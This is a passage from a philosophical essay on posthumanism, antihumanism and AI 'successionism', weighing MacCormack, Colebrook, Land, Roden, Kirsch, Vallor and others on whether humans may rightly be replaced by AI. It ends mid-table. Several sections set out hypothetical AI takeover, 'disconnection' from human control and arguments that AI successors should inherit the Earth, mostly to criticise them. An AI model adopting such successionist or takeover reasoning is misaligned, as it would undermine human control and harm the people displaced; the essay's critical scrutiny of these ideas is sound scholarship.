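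MacCormack's tone is more cheerful than her proposal. Stephen Alexander, a hostile reviewer, reports in *The Ahuman Manifesto by Patricia MacCormack* that she intends the book as a work of joy and "radical compassion", meaning a kind of grace that people should extend to all life on Earth. According to The Blaze's *Professor we can fight climate change by not having any more babies*, the book is less about death than about "celebrating the tools that exist to care for a decelerating Earth".

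There is some tension between this compassion and her view of consent. She criticises scholars of animal studies for speaking on behalf of animals, which can neither agree nor answer back. But she has to speak for them too when she concludes that they would be better off without people. She is probably right about orangutans, but it is less clear for dogs, since many depend on people for food. Most humans have not agreed to the plan either, and like Shiller's, it would fail if even a minority kept having children.

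MacCormack and Shiller would both let humanity die out by having no children, but MacCormack wants to leave the Earth to the animals, while Shiller wants artificial beings to have its resources and is willing to consider eradicating animals as well. MacCormack offers the "ahuman" as her own alternative to "posthuman" thought, and her publisher promises a way beyond both posthumanism and transhumanism, with "connectivity (actual not virtual)". This slogan is not a theory of technology, but it does not suggest that she hopes for digital successors. An AI economy that replaced people and then covered the land with data centres would defeat her purpose.

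MacCormack would find it harder to oppose an AI that prevented all human births, looked after the people already alive and restored the forests. She could object that nobody had chosen this, because her plan depends on people giving up reproduction out of compassion, but she could not object to the result.

### Colebrook on refusing to assume that survival is good

Claire Colebrook, the source of Schuster and Woods's criticism of Bostrom's faith in intelligence, can sound just as bleak. She has endorsed the idea that there is "no intrinsic value to the species". When universities were cutting humanities departments, she suggested that a "joyously destructive and active nihilism" might preserve what people valued in those departments better than clinging to survival would. She hinted that the same might be true of humanity.

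In *Extinction and the Anthropocene*, an interview with Colebrook for the journal *New Formations*, Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) press her on whether facing extinction squarely would lead to indifference, despair or "programmatic species-suicide", or to the practical reforms that she seems to regard as futile.

She replies that the first step to living well would be to accept that "this world will end (regardless of whether it should or not)". By "this world" she mostly means the life of private owners and consumers in modern states. She thinks people who cannot imagine its end will do almost anything to preserve it, from rescuing banks to fighting wars, while those who accept its end can ask how else they might live. Her examples are modest and all require living people: neighbours who try to buy nothing, academics who publish their work free online, and women who help others travel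 to another American state for an abortion.

Colebrook is hard to interpret because she deliberately uses "extinction" in two senses. She imagines two overlapping circles, one containing every human who has ever lived and the other containing those who thought of themselves as sharing rights with all other humans. The circles differ because *Homo sapiens* existed long before anyone had this idea of humanity and could outlast it. She thinks people who dread the end of humanity mainly dread losing the form of humanity in which they recognise themselves.

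Her later book *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* looks for this fear in post-apocalyptic films. In these films, most people die or become inhuman, yet the survivors are still supposed to have saved the world. Colebrook adds that what audiences fear as the end of the world has already happened to other people, in the conquest of the Americas after 1492 and its aftermath. Their descendants often found ways to live after it. She thinks theorists should pay more attention to these ways of living than to the horror of losing the protection of a state.

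Colebrook is arguing for letting a particular civilisation end. Readers will take this as an argument about the species only if they forget that she uses the word in two senses. Even her claim that the species has no intrinsic value is less alarming than it sounds. She explains that the present form of human life seems absolutely valuable to those inside it but has no necessary value beyond their attachments. Someone could accept this and still think it terrible to kill seven people or seven billion, because each of their lives matters, rather than the survival of a biological category. Colebrook does not make this point in the interview, though it would have prevented some misunderstanding of her view.

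The interviewers also cite the critic Timothy Clark, who finds in Colebrook's work "an odd kind of intellectual exaltation" about extinction. Clark argues that there is little point in denouncing humanism without a better standard in mind. Colebrook does offer a standard in her answer, objecting that the dominant way of life leaves no room for any other, including those of people who live with less and of other species. An AI system that reorganised the whole planet around its own growth would be at least as bad by this standard.

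Her weakest claim is that accepting the end would improve people's behaviour. Bennett and colleagues ask why acceptance would not make people more reckless. She points to movements that refuse profit and extraction, but these show only that some people respond well.

Like any biologist, Colebrook treats human extinction as certain to happen eventually. She refuses to assume that survival is good, but she does not recommend extinction. She shares part of MacCormack's premise, since she has written that humanity "is and must be parasitic", but her reason is that any body has to consume what surrounds it. She also distrusts any viewpoint from which "the human" looks like "an unworthy species". She does not look forward to AI heirs either. According to the publisher's summary of Colebrook (2014), *Death of the PostHuman*, there can be no "redemptive post-human future" in which the species escapes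 its own short-sightedness.

### Land on machines without humans

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, is a much better example for the critics. He drew on some of the same French theory as Colebrook and Braidotti and came to welcome machines that would leave humanity behind. He gave a talk called "Meltdown" in 1994, according to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). d'Ancona, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, quotes his best-known line from that year: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

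In their introduction to Land's collected writings, *Fanged Noumena*, Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier explain how Land came to this view. Their account begins with Immanuel Kant, who argued that people can experience things only in forms that their own minds supply, such as space and time. Most philosophers take this as a theory of knowledge, but Land saw it as a kind of border control, in which the mind admits what is foreign to it only on terms it has already set.

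Land thought that capitalism works in the same way, because it depends on outsiders whom it also tries to keep out. His example was apartheid in South Africa, which forced black workers into the labour market but made them live elsewhere. In his view, modern societies are stuck halfway, because trade tends to break down families, tribes and nations by mixing people together, but governments and families then restore the old barriers.

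Land took from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus* the idea that desire is an impersonal process that produces individual people rather than beginning in them, and so is not specifically human. He concluded that revolution means releasing this process from everything that confines it. In his early essays he expected militant feminists to do this by destroying patriarchy, nationalism and racism. He later relied on markets and technology instead, and wanted to speed up capitalism's destruction of society, which Marxists wanted to criticise. By this stage he saw humanity as one more thing that confined the process, and he called humanity's defences the "Human Security System".

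Even if Land is right that desire is impersonal, it does not follow that people should release it, just as a river being older than its dam is no reason to blow up the dam. Land needs the further premise that contact with the unknown matters more than what happens to people. Mackay and Brassier say that he also changed his sources by removing every trace of vitalism, the belief that life has a creative force of its own. Braidotti also draws on Deleuze, but she celebrates life and feels bound by duties to future generations. Land kept neither commitment, so he had no reason to prefer organisms to machines.

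Land's position is stranger than that of the successionists. Shiller thinks that artificial beings could be happier than humans, and Faggella hopes that they will be wiser. Land's case depends on neither claim, so doubts about whether machines can feel do not weaken it, but it gives a reason to welcome the machines only to people who already share his taste for the unknown. Mind Matters' *There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That’s Good!* (2026), a comment on the philosopher Vincent Lê's essay about Land, contrasts this "no-human future" with the transhuman one that most technologists promise. Even Verdon's accelerationism, which shares its name with Land's, sometimes claims to value human flourishing.

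It is less clear whether Land recommends the end of humanity or only predicts it. Land's writings of the 1990s welcome it. The later essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* argues that societies are losing the time they need to make decisions, so that "events increasingly just happen". If nobody can decide anything, there is no point in recommending anything. Like Sutton's appeal to inevitability, this argument leaves a gap between predicting the end of humanity and recommending it.

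The predictions are also hard to take literally. Land mixed philosophy with horror stories and science-fiction films. His editors describe a runaway process in his work that reaches "infinite density" in 2012, and nothing of the kind happened that year. If a defender replies that fiction shouldn't be read as a forecast, the same applies to the line about nothing human surviving.

Critics within theory have mostly attacked his philosophy. An essay in e-flux objects that he flattens real distinctions into one crude system and so cannot distinguish thinking from being. This is a serious problem because he welcomes machine intelligence in particular. If everything is one accelerating process, he needs to explain why a thinking machine is a better outcome than an unthinking process such as a large fire. The essay also complains that capitalism has stopped producing anything radically new and that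 technology now mainly serves the individual consumer. Recent progress in AI has made that complaint less convincing.

Land's antihumanism did not make it inevitable that he would side with the machines. Verso Books' *On Nick Land* declines to read his later positions back into his early work, because a line of thought can always go several ways. In *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, Pelotas Rios (2025) finds the image of a queer future in the early texts, and reports that Land himself says they belong to "another life". The same antihumanism can therefore support quite different politics, although nothing in it ruled out Land's choice.

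### Roden on successors nobody can judge

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the British philosopher David Roden asks what it would mean for technology to produce beings that are no longer human, and whether people could know anything about them beforehand. He calls his view speculative posthumanism to distinguish it from critical posthumanism. He claims that such beings could exist but, unlike transhumanists, does not claim that they would be an improvement.

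Roden defines posthumans by their relation to what he calls the "wide human", rather than by their intelligence or bodies. The wide human is the whole system of people together with the things that have roles in it, including tools such as tractors, domestic animals such as sheepdogs, and institutions. His disconnection thesis holds, roughly, that a posthuman is something that descends from this system through technological change and has become able to live and act outside it. The descent need not be biological, so an AI system could qualify.

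Disconnection, in Roden's sense, is like a dog running away and surviving in the wild, where it no longer lives by serving human purposes, though the dog is not a posthuman because no technology changed it. A superintelligent AI that faithfully ran a company for its shareholders would still be part of the wide human, while a much less intelligent system that obtained its own power, repaired itself and pursued its own ends could be posthuman. Disconnection is therefore close to what people who warn about AI call loss of control, except that Roden's term does not imply that anything has gone wrong. It does not imply extinction either, since posthumans might leave humans alone.

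Roden then argues that people cannot judge in advance what posthuman lives would be worth. A basic structure shared by all minds would give them a starting point, but he argues that people do not know even their own minds well enough to say what that structure is. For instance, they can distinguish two very similar shades of red side by side but cannot recognise either shade the next day, so their experience contains more than they can remember or describe. On his view, introspection is too poor a guide to human experience to show what every possible mind must be like.

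Faggella wants people to approve their successor before handing over to it, but if Roden is right, they could not know what they were approving.

Roden concludes that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. He reasons that present technology might one day lead to posthumans, so people have an interest in knowing what such beings would be like, and that the only way to find out is to encounter them.

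The interest may be real, but it is weak compared with the risk, which Roden acknowledges. Someone who finds an unknown mushroom has an interest in knowing whether it is poisonous, but this gives her very little reason to eat it. A disconnection might also be irreversible, and would then fail Herbrechter's test of keeping future decisions open.

Roden's uncertainty also covers less than it appears to. People may be unable to judge posthumans' art, pleasures or friendships, but they can judge what posthumans might do to them. A villager can know that she doesn't want an invading army to burn down her house without understanding its poetry. Roden neither predicts nor recommends human extinction, and his case for making posthumans rests on curiosity about the unknown, not contempt for humans. But he could give people alive now more help in deciding whether to take the risk.

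### How critical posthumanists separate themselves

Critical posthumanists can point out that most of these writers use other labels for their work. MacCormack prefers "ahuman", Roden calls his posthumanism speculative, and Colebrook calls posthumanism "basic humanism" because it still describes humans as creative beings who make themselves. But a different label doesn't always mark a disagreement. Nina Lykke, a professor of gender studies whose own work draws on posthumanist theory, praises *The Ahuman Manifesto* for urging action "for the other at the expense of the (human) self".

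Some critical theorists recognize that decentering the human is not enough on its own. In *Anthropocene Afterlives*, Rosenthal (2023) wants to resist "the most pernicious visions of post- and transhuman futures", which he connects with capitalism's exploitation of the planet. He argues that appeals to people's "in- or non-humanity", or to their eventual extinction, are insufficient, and that theorists must first explain what allows people to deny such truths. He looks for an explanation in *The Possibility of an Island*, Michel Houellebecq's novel about posthuman immortality.

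Critical posthumanists have a real argument against Land. He thinks events have escaped everyone's control, while Herbrechter replies that AI gains power only because particular people and companies give it to them. If Herbrechter is right, others could hold those people and companies to account and stop them from doing so. Braidotti's objection to rule by a few technology companies also applies, since Land would remove the last restraints on the markets that made them rich.

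They have much less to say against MacCormack. Herbrechter holds that humans must stay involved because they are responsible for the damage they have done. But MacCormack could agree and ask the last few generations to clean up the rivers and dismantle the nuclear power stations before they die, which would postpone extinction without ruling it out. Herbrechter's idea of justice also covers humans, but it is hard to name a human whom voluntary childlessness would wrong. Braidotti appeals to future generations, but MacCormack is asking whether there should be any. Spinoza's principle that everything strives to go on existing does not settle this either, because people can want to live without wanting children.

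Critical posthumanists mostly respond to voluntary extinction by asserting that humanity should continue. An AI takeover differs from voluntary extinction because the people it killed or ruled would not have chosen it. Braidotti's demand for democratic decision-making and Herbrechter's concern for every inhabitant of the planet both give reasons to oppose a takeover, even if neither theorist can explain why there should be humans in a thousand years.

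## Humanist critics of decentering

Humanist critics are not surprised that critical posthumanists struggle to explain why there should be humans in a thousand years. They think that repeatedly arguing that humans deserve no special place weakens the ordinary conviction that humanity should survive and run its own affairs. Some want to restore that conviction by putting humans back above the rest of creation, while others think people can defend humanity without ranking it above anything.

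A careful critic can start from the fact that most people resist rule by AI because they assume, without argument, that humans should make the important decisions. Anyone who proposes otherwise therefore has to justify it. Suppose a city is considering letting an AI system decide which families get public housing. While officials share the assumption, the company selling the system has to prove that the change is worth making. Once officials have learned to see the assumption as a prejudice, they have to prove that caseworkers do something the software cannot. Because the software is faster and cheaper, officials may lose that argument in one department after another, until people no longer run the city, even though nobody proposed that outcome.

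The law professor Frank Pasquale thinks much educated opinion has already moved this way. In a symposium on Kirsch's book in Commonweal, he describes a "posthumanist consensus" that the idea of the human is no longer a reliable guide to what people ought to do. He traces this consensus to Hume and Darwin as well as to postmodern theory, so critical posthumanists would be only partly to blame.

If the critics are right, people who have absorbed posthumanist ideas should resist automation less than others do. None of these critics tests this prediction, and their evidence comes from what philosophers, activists and engineers have published.

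### Kirsch's two wings

Kirsch offers the most evidence of this kind. His Atlantic essay *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, adapted from his book, begins with Foucault, who wrote in 1966 that "man" was a recent invention and might one day vanish like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Foucault meant the concept of man, and the prospect relieved him because people could then think of themselves differently. Kirsch points out that people have to be alive to form a new concept of themselves. He says that even the most radical thinkers of the last century stopped short of welcoming human extinction, but that some of their successors welcome it.

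He divides these successors into two groups. "Anthropocene antihumanists" think that humans have ruined the Earth and should accept their own disappearance as just punishment. Transhumanists want more intelligent beings to take over from *Homo sapiens*. Kirsch admits that members of the two groups often want nothing to do with each other. In *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a letter about the book, its publisher, Columbia Global Reports, says that he calls both groups strains of "posthumanism", a word that already had several other meanings.

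Kirsch's case for treating the antihumanists and transhumanists as one revolt consists mainly of parallels. Both groups picture a world from which humans have disappeared, "and rightfully so". The antihumanists reject humanity's traditional role as the most important being in creation. The transhumanists think that the universe would be meaningless without minds, but do not think those minds have to be human. Kirsch also finds a logic of sacrifice in both, which he sums up as "we give our life meaning by giving it up." He predicts that the two groups will often take the same side in politics. He imagines them agreeing that humans should make way for "wiser virtual beings who tread more lightly on the planet," in a passage from his book that Gilbert Meilaender quotes in Commonweal.

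The parallels between antihumanism and transhumanism are weaker than they look, because people can reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. The idea of sacrifice fits MacCormack's position but not that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Kirsch's main transhumanists. Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern of information, so he thinks someone who uploaded her mind would survive and lose only a fragile body. Cooper (2023), in *A World Beyond Us*, also thinks that Kirsch exaggerates how much the two groups have in common. Antihumanists consider humanity morally dreadful, whereas transhumanists tend to consider it immature. Cooper adds that if people were as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists say, there would be little reason to trust any posthumans they built.

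Cooper states the shared belief more modestly, as the claim that humans are not the only source or possessors of value. Both groups hold this belief, but so does anyone who thinks a hen's pain matters to the hen. It explains how someone could find value in a world without humans, but not why anyone would prefer that world.

The philosopher David Benatar argues that it is wrong to have children because coming into existence harms them. Some opponents object that without humans there would be no moral agents left, and Benatar replies that this concern reflects an "inappropriate sense of self-importance". Decentering helps him dismiss this objection, but his case against having children rests instead on the suffering in every life, and he extends it to other animals that can suffer. Someone who thought humans the noblest creatures on Earth could accept his reasoning and conclude that it would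 be kinder not to create any more of them.

Kirsch also includes thinkers who are much closer to critical posthumanism. The publisher's description on NetGalley lists Jane Bennett, a political theorist who attributes a kind of agency to things such as electricity grids. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *It's the End of the World as They Know It*, the book also covers Timothy Morton, who urges solidarity with "non-human people", including plants and rocks. Bennett and Morton want humans to take other things more seriously, but they don't call for human extinction. In *The Revolt Against Humanity by Adam Kirsch*, Kidd asks whether the antihumanists mean the end of humankind or only of certain ways of life. The green activist Rupert Read, for example, thinks that consumer civilisation is finished but that a better one might follow.

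Kirsch is less clear about what he would put in place of these views. Meilaender quotes his definition of humanism as the belief that "the individual human being is the source of all value". This is a strong form of human exceptionalism, yet Kirsch doubts that it can stop the transhumanists, who claim to honour the same "freedom, reason, moral autonomy" as humanists. Kirsch says that a humanist who forbids them to go further is setting "an arbitrary limit to progress", like any reactionary. Meilaender complains that the book ends by suggesting that even a true humanist might have to welcome a world without humans, however sadly.

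This concession weakens the charge against critical posthumanists more than it supports it. The charge assumes that people must believe in human exceptionalism to object to disempowerment. But if humans are exceptional because they reason and choose freely, a machine that did both better would have a stronger claim to their position. Kirsch sees that this kind of exceptionalism can lead to the same conclusion as the revolt he describes.

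### Vallor on the extra step

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people were right to drop the idea of human superiority. But in an interview about the appeal of transhumanism, she says they then slide into concluding that humans need not be part of the story at all.

Denying that humans rank above whales is not an argument for a world without humans, just as a mother who tells her eldest son that he is no better than his sisters has not told him to leave home. Vallor therefore accepts what critical posthumanists say about rank and still objects to replacement, which the charge implies nobody can consistently do. She criticises people who take the extra step from denying human superiority to favouring replacement.

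Vallor blames the AI industry's language for part of the slide. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) describes a conference in September 2023 where she questioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people could lose control to "superhuman" AI. She agreed with him that building powerful, unreliable systems into weapons and critical infrastructure is dangerous. But she asked how a system with no self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. In her view, the word "superhuman" obscures what people value about being human. A crane lifts far more than any weightlifter, but nobody thinks it is a superior kind of person.

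If she is right, people who have never heard of Braidotti can lose confidence in humanity by measuring themselves by how quickly they produce correct answers and noticing that machines are faster. Critical posthumanists reject that measure too, because it ranks every being by a single ability.

Vallor's argument is weaker against Bengio's warning, which only needs "superhuman" to describe what a system can do. An AI system could outmanoeuvre a government without any inner life, just as a chess program beats its opponent without enjoying the game. Her argument works better against successionists. She writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning that it experiences nothing. If Faggella's worthy successor were also dark inside, nobody would be there to enjoy the higher goods he expects it to discover. But this reply would fail if a future system became conscious, and Vallor would then have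 to rely on her point about the extra step.

Pasquale also wants to deflate AI, which he thinks may work better than praising humanity. He jokes about a "Great Chain of Bing", which ranks the computer above the programmer and the programmer above everyone else. His evidence from 2023 includes a method for beating the best Go program, a chatbot's false allegations of abuse against a professor, and crashes by self-driving cars in San Francisco. Much of this evidence is now dated, and a defence that depends on AI being unimpressive gets weaker as AI improves. His advice to look at the companies behind the machines is more durable. He points out that a chief executive who calls the merger of humans and machines unstoppable may profit if others believe him. Regulators can impose duties on such a company however capable its products are.

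### Samuel and value to someone

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article about successionists, wants a new humanism that does not depend on ranking beings. She starts from the idea that value is always value to someone. On her view, successionists, who often speak as if the universe itself could be better or worse off, have to say for whom. An otter is valuable to itself and its young, and a coral reef to the fish that live in it. Humans are valuable to humans, and they can defend themselves on that basis without claiming to be valuable to the universe itself. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's own species in much the same way.

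This is a good answer to Sutton and Verdon, who appeal to the direction of cosmic history, because stars and the laws of thermodynamics have no interests that humans would harm by staying.

Shiller is harder to answer this way, because he can accept that value is always value to someone. His artificial beings would be valuable to themselves, and there would be more of them, with better lives. To reject his argument, Samuel also has to deny that people must choose whichever future contains the most total welfare.

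Her "we" raises another difficulty, because the slaveholders of Virginia were also valuable to one another, and some defended slavery as loyalty to their own kind. Loyalty can justify a parent in saving her own child first from a fire, but not in burning down the neighbours' house to keep the child warm. Samuel's principle at least suggests where the limit lies, since the neighbours are valuable to themselves too. AI systems would also be valuable to themselves if they came to care what happened to them, but, as with Page's digital minds, this would not oblige humans to step aside.

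### Dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Three days before Samuel's article appeared, the Vatican released a very different defence of humanity. Pope Leo XIV had signed the encyclical on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

Pope Leo XIV uses "posthumanism" to mean the hope of surpassing the human species and beginning a new stage of evolution, which is much closer to Faggella's view than to Herbrechter's. He has some sympathy for it. In a passage that Secolo d'Italia's *Tra Babele e Gerusalemme* (2026) quotes, he sees transhumanism and "some posthumanist currents" as expressing a desire everyone shares for a fuller life with less frailty and suffering. He replies that the Incarnation, in which Christians believe God became human, opens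 a different way.

Meilaender argues that if God took on a human body, people need not regard their own bodies as defective equipment. He adds that mortal lives have a shape, and borrows an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. A grandmother of 60, a mother of 35 and a daughter of 9 are at very different stages of life, but if they were 10,060, 10,035 and 10,009, they would be at nearly the same stage. Hayles and Wolfe could agree with much of this without accepting the theology.

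Gibraltar Chronicle's *Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* reports that the Pope also says AI has no body, feels neither pain nor joy, does not know love or friendship, and has no conscience with which to judge good and evil. Engineers might one day build AI that has some of these things. But he also calls the dignity of the person "inalienable", and Catholics believe that people have this dignity because God made them in his own image, not because of what they can do, so a newborn baby has it in full. No advance in AI could take it away, which makes this the most secure of the humanist positions for those who believe it, though it gives nobody else a reason to agree.

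Several of the Pope's practical arguments don't depend on a religious premise. He warns that a society that treats being human as a defect to correct will more easily regard some lives as less useful and justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress. The people he worries about would sacrifice others, unlike those Kirsch writes about, who would sacrifice themselves. Like Krook, he also fears that people who hand every task to automated systems will lose the habit of thinking critically.

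He judges the concentration of digital power by the principles of Catholic social teaching, including subsidiarity, which holds that a higher authority should not take over what individuals and smaller groups can do for themselves. A national ministry should leave a village to run its own school, even if the ministry could run it more efficiently. Subsidiarity therefore counts against a benevolent AI that takes decisions away from people because it decides better. A believer can apply this principle to Teslo's story without first settling whether humans are superior to machines.

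### Carrigan, Donati and legal persons

The sociologist Mark Carrigan is more worried about the legal uses of posthumanism than about extinction. In *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim*, he returns to an earlier criticism of Braidotti, who he thinks assumes that extending legal standing beyond humans is always progressive. He can see why someone would want to extend it to nature, but he worries that a company that replaced its workers with robots might use the robots' legal standing to protect itself from challenges to the redundancies. He has a similar worry about "data doubles", the profiles that platforms compile from people's online activity. If these profiles had some legal independence, people might find it harder to claim the data as their own.

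Carrigan thinks that two developments now make this more pressing. AI companies have begun to study the welfare of their models, and Anthropic has hired a researcher to do so. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, has argued in a US federal court that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects its chatbots' output. Carrigan quotes Sasha Fegan, who fears that the two developments could converge. If they did, a company might fight regulation on behalf of its own product.

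Carrigan says only that posthumanists have contributed to a climate in which absurd proposals can seem viable, not that they are responsible for these developments. Even this may overstate their influence. Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech, an argument that does not require a chatbot to be a person. The law has also treated companies as persons for at least two hundred years, as Carrigan himself notes, and the judges who did this were not questioning human superiority.

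His warning is still useful because it shows that legal rights help whoever exercises them. The Whanganui River has guardians who speak for it, but if a chatbot had legal rights, its guardian might well be the company that sells it.

Carrigan wants to reject personhood for language models without falling back on what he calls "reactionary humanism". He draws on the Italian sociologist Pierpaolo Donati, who argues that humanists weaken their position if they define humans by their individual capacities. Someone who says that humans are special because they play chess has to name another ability once a computer wins. If she then chooses translation, and later poetry, she has to change her answer each time machines acquire the ability.

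The argument undermines human exceptionalism but not everything humanists believe. If a machine learns to love, a woman still loves her friends as much as before, though she can no longer claim that only humans can love. Capacities such as feeling pain can therefore still explain why humans have moral standing, even if they are not unique to humans.

Donati calls his alternative relational humanism. Traditional humanists, as he describes them, treat a person as complete before she enters into relationships. Their opponents think she has no given nature and defines herself by her opposition to others. Donati holds that relationships with others help to make someone a person. He also thinks that some goods belong to the relationship itself, such as the trust between two old friends, which neither could take away and use with someone else. A machine might give better advice than either friend,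 but that would not make it part of their friendship.

This approach avoids comparing people's abilities with those of machines. But many people now have something like a relationship with a chatbot. If Carrigan replies that the chatbot does not really care about them, he is appealing to a capacity again, and the retreat could resume. He would do better to say that people already depend on one another, and that a newcomer has no right to break up those relationships, even if people might also form relationships with it.

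### The posthumanist reply

Herbrechter and other critical posthumanists expect a new humanism to bring back the old one's exclusions and its drive for technological mastery.

Kirsch himself supplies evidence about exclusion when he discusses Leon Kass, a conservative bioethicist who opposed human cloning by appealing to the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust can reveal moral limits before people can explain them. According to Cooper, Kirsch points out that people once defended bans on homosexuality and racial mixing in the same way. Meilaender defends Kass by arguing that people need trained emotions as well as reason, but he does not explain how to tell well-trained disgust from prejudice.

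In *The "we" trap*, Steel criticises Kirsch for writing as if an undifferentiated "we" had ruined the planet. Steel argues that a small minority caused most of global warming, and that even within New York City responsibility varies by neighbourhood. A humanist who calls on "us" to defend ourselves against AI can make a similar mistake, because that "us" includes the people who own the AI companies.

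The history of humanism supports both sides, however. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas were truly human and that nobody should enslave them. British abolitionists later printed "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" beneath a picture of a man in chains, and this appeal to common humanity was one of their best arguments. But the appeal requires only that people be equal to one another, not that they be superior to other animals, so critical posthumanists can keep the equality and reject the ranking.

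The complaint about technological mastery has gained force now that engineers describe human bodies and minds as inefficient, because people who treat forests and animals as raw material may come to treat humans the same way. This is a serious objection to any humanist who bases human dignity on superior reason, and it explains Kirsch's dilemma. It does not apply to Vallor, who does not claim that humans are superior. It also largely does not apply to Samuel, although her principle needs to say more about what humans may do to beings that are less valuable to humans than humans themselves are.

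### Which proposals a posthumanist could accept

A critical posthumanist could not accept Kirsch's definition of humanism, because it makes humans the source of all value, or the Pope's account of why people have dignity, because it sets them apart from every other creature. But she could join the Pope in defending subsidiarity and in opposing the concentration of power, as Braidotti does on other grounds. She could just as easily accept Pasquale's call to regulate AI companies.

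She could also agree with Vallor that people should not take the extra step. Hayles would object to Vallor's sharp line between conscious minds and mechanical tools, but Vallor's argument about the extra step doesn't depend on that line. Samuel's principle would be acceptable if it protected otters and hens from humans as well as humans from machines. Relational humanism would need the smallest change. Haraway already thinks that dogs and people have made each other what they are, so she would only ask Donati to include dogs in his account.

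The careful critic and the posthumanist still disagree about the assumption that humans should decide, which the critic fears losing. A posthumanist could replace it with the rule that people who have to live under a decision should be able to challenge it and remove whoever made it. This rule would put the burden of proof in the city's housing case back on the company selling the software. It would also give families grounds to object to a human official they could not remove, which the old assumption does not.

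## Whether giving up human superiority makes humans replaceable

A rule that lets people remove whoever governs them is useful only while people exist, so critical posthumanists also need a reason to want humans to survive. Anyone who accepts step (2) of the charge will say that critical posthumanists gave up the only such reason when they gave up human superiority. If a person matters no more than any other being that thinks and feels, the world seems to lose nothing when a happier being replaces her.

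Dog owners' attitudes are a reason to doubt that giving up human superiority makes humans replaceable. Few owners think their dog is superior to other dogs. But the owner of an old dog would be horrified if the vet killed it to make room for a livelier puppy, even if the puppy was enjoying itself. She treats her dog as irreplaceable without thinking it superior. She may be confused, but a critic would need an argument about replacement to show that, because she doesn't claim that her dog ranks above others.

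### What the charge has to add

The charge runs together claims that are better kept apart:

- **Rank:** humans matter more than other beings.
- **Equality:** humans' interests count as much as the similar interests of other beings, and no more.
- **Replacement:** humans may rightly give way to beings whose lives contain more value.

Critical posthumanists deny that humans are superior to other beings, and many of them accept something like equality between humans and nonhumans. Neither position commits them to the further claim that humans are replaceable, which Vallor warns against.

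To get from Equality to Replacement, a critic has to add two ideas. The first is impartial summing, which means adding up the value in every life, no matter whose it is, and preferring the outcome with the largest total. The second is replaceability, the idea that a new being can fully make up for a lost one. A doctor in a field hospital sums impartially when she treats five soldiers before one. But she would not let a soldier die so that a couple could have two babies, because she does not think the babies would make up for him. Someone who accepted replaceability but not summing would think a swap harmless but see no reason to carry it out.

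Classical utilitarians accept both ideas. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that on their view morality can require someone to end a person's worthwhile life to create a new one. Even a utilitarian who counted only human happiness, and so ranked humans above everything else on Earth, would have to let happier humans replace less happy ones. Human exceptionalism therefore limits who may replace people but doesn't protect them from being replaced.

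*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to step (2). It argues that the usual case for delay rests on "an implicit speciesist assumption", because it depends more on a preference for the human species than on impartial concern for well-being. This may be true of some utilitarians, but it does not fit people who want delay because AI might kill their neighbours. They would object just as strongly to a chemical plant that might do the same, and nobody would call that objection speciesist.

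### Singer's argument about animals

The philosopher Peter Singer's work on animals made replaceability a well-known problem. According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer took the term "speciesism" from Richard Ryder and used it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He also drew on Henry Sidgwick's remark that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. This principle, Equality, does not imply that anyone is replaceable.

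The argument for replacement came from defenders of meat-eating. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without that demand there would be hardly any pigs. The same argument can be made about hens.

1. A hen on a good farm has a pleasant life.
2. If the farmer kills her painlessly, the world loses the pleasure she would still have had.
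3. If he then raises another hen who would not otherwise have lived, and whose life is just as pleasant, the world gains as much as it lost.
4. So if hens matter only for the pleasure in their lives, the farmer has done nothing wrong.

Singer first replied that nobody does a hen a favour by creating her, because she doesn't exist beforehand. He later found this reply too hasty. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, although that child doesn't exist beforehand either. If a life's badness can count against creating it, it is hard to see why its goodness should never count in favour. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he accepted the argument for animals that feel pleasure and pain but have no sense of themselves as living through time, but rejected it for self-aware beings. For example, if a woman halfway through training as a nurse wants to finish,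 her death thwarts that desire even if someone else becomes a nurse instead.

Singer, the best-known opponent of speciesism, denied Rank without concluding that ordinary adults are replaceable. But his view protects only individuals with plans, not their species, so it does not count against the peaceful dying-out that Shiller proposes. The protection also depends on a mental ability that AI systems might come to share, and critical posthumanists may see this criterion as another ranking with humans near the top. Singer has since moved towards a utilitarianism that counts only pleasure and suffering, which makes it harder to exempt anyone from replaceability.

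Tom Regan, who argued for animal rights, rejected the whole approach. He said that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing the liquid but not the cup. Regan thought that humans and many animals have value in themselves, and have it equally. He therefore denied both Rank and Replacement.

### Ten humans and a hundred AI minds

Suppose ten humans live on an island, each with a welfare of 10. A company could use the island to run a hundred AI minds instead. Suppose these minds would be conscious and would also have a welfare of 10 each. Nobody can measure welfare like this, but the numbers make it easier to see where the moral views differ.

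It matters whether the island has enough power for everyone. In the scarce case, the island supplies 100 units of power, an AI mind uses one and a human uses five. The ten humans use 50 units, which leaves enough for 50 AI minds.

| Outcome | Total welfare if the AI minds can feel | Total welfare if they feel nothing |
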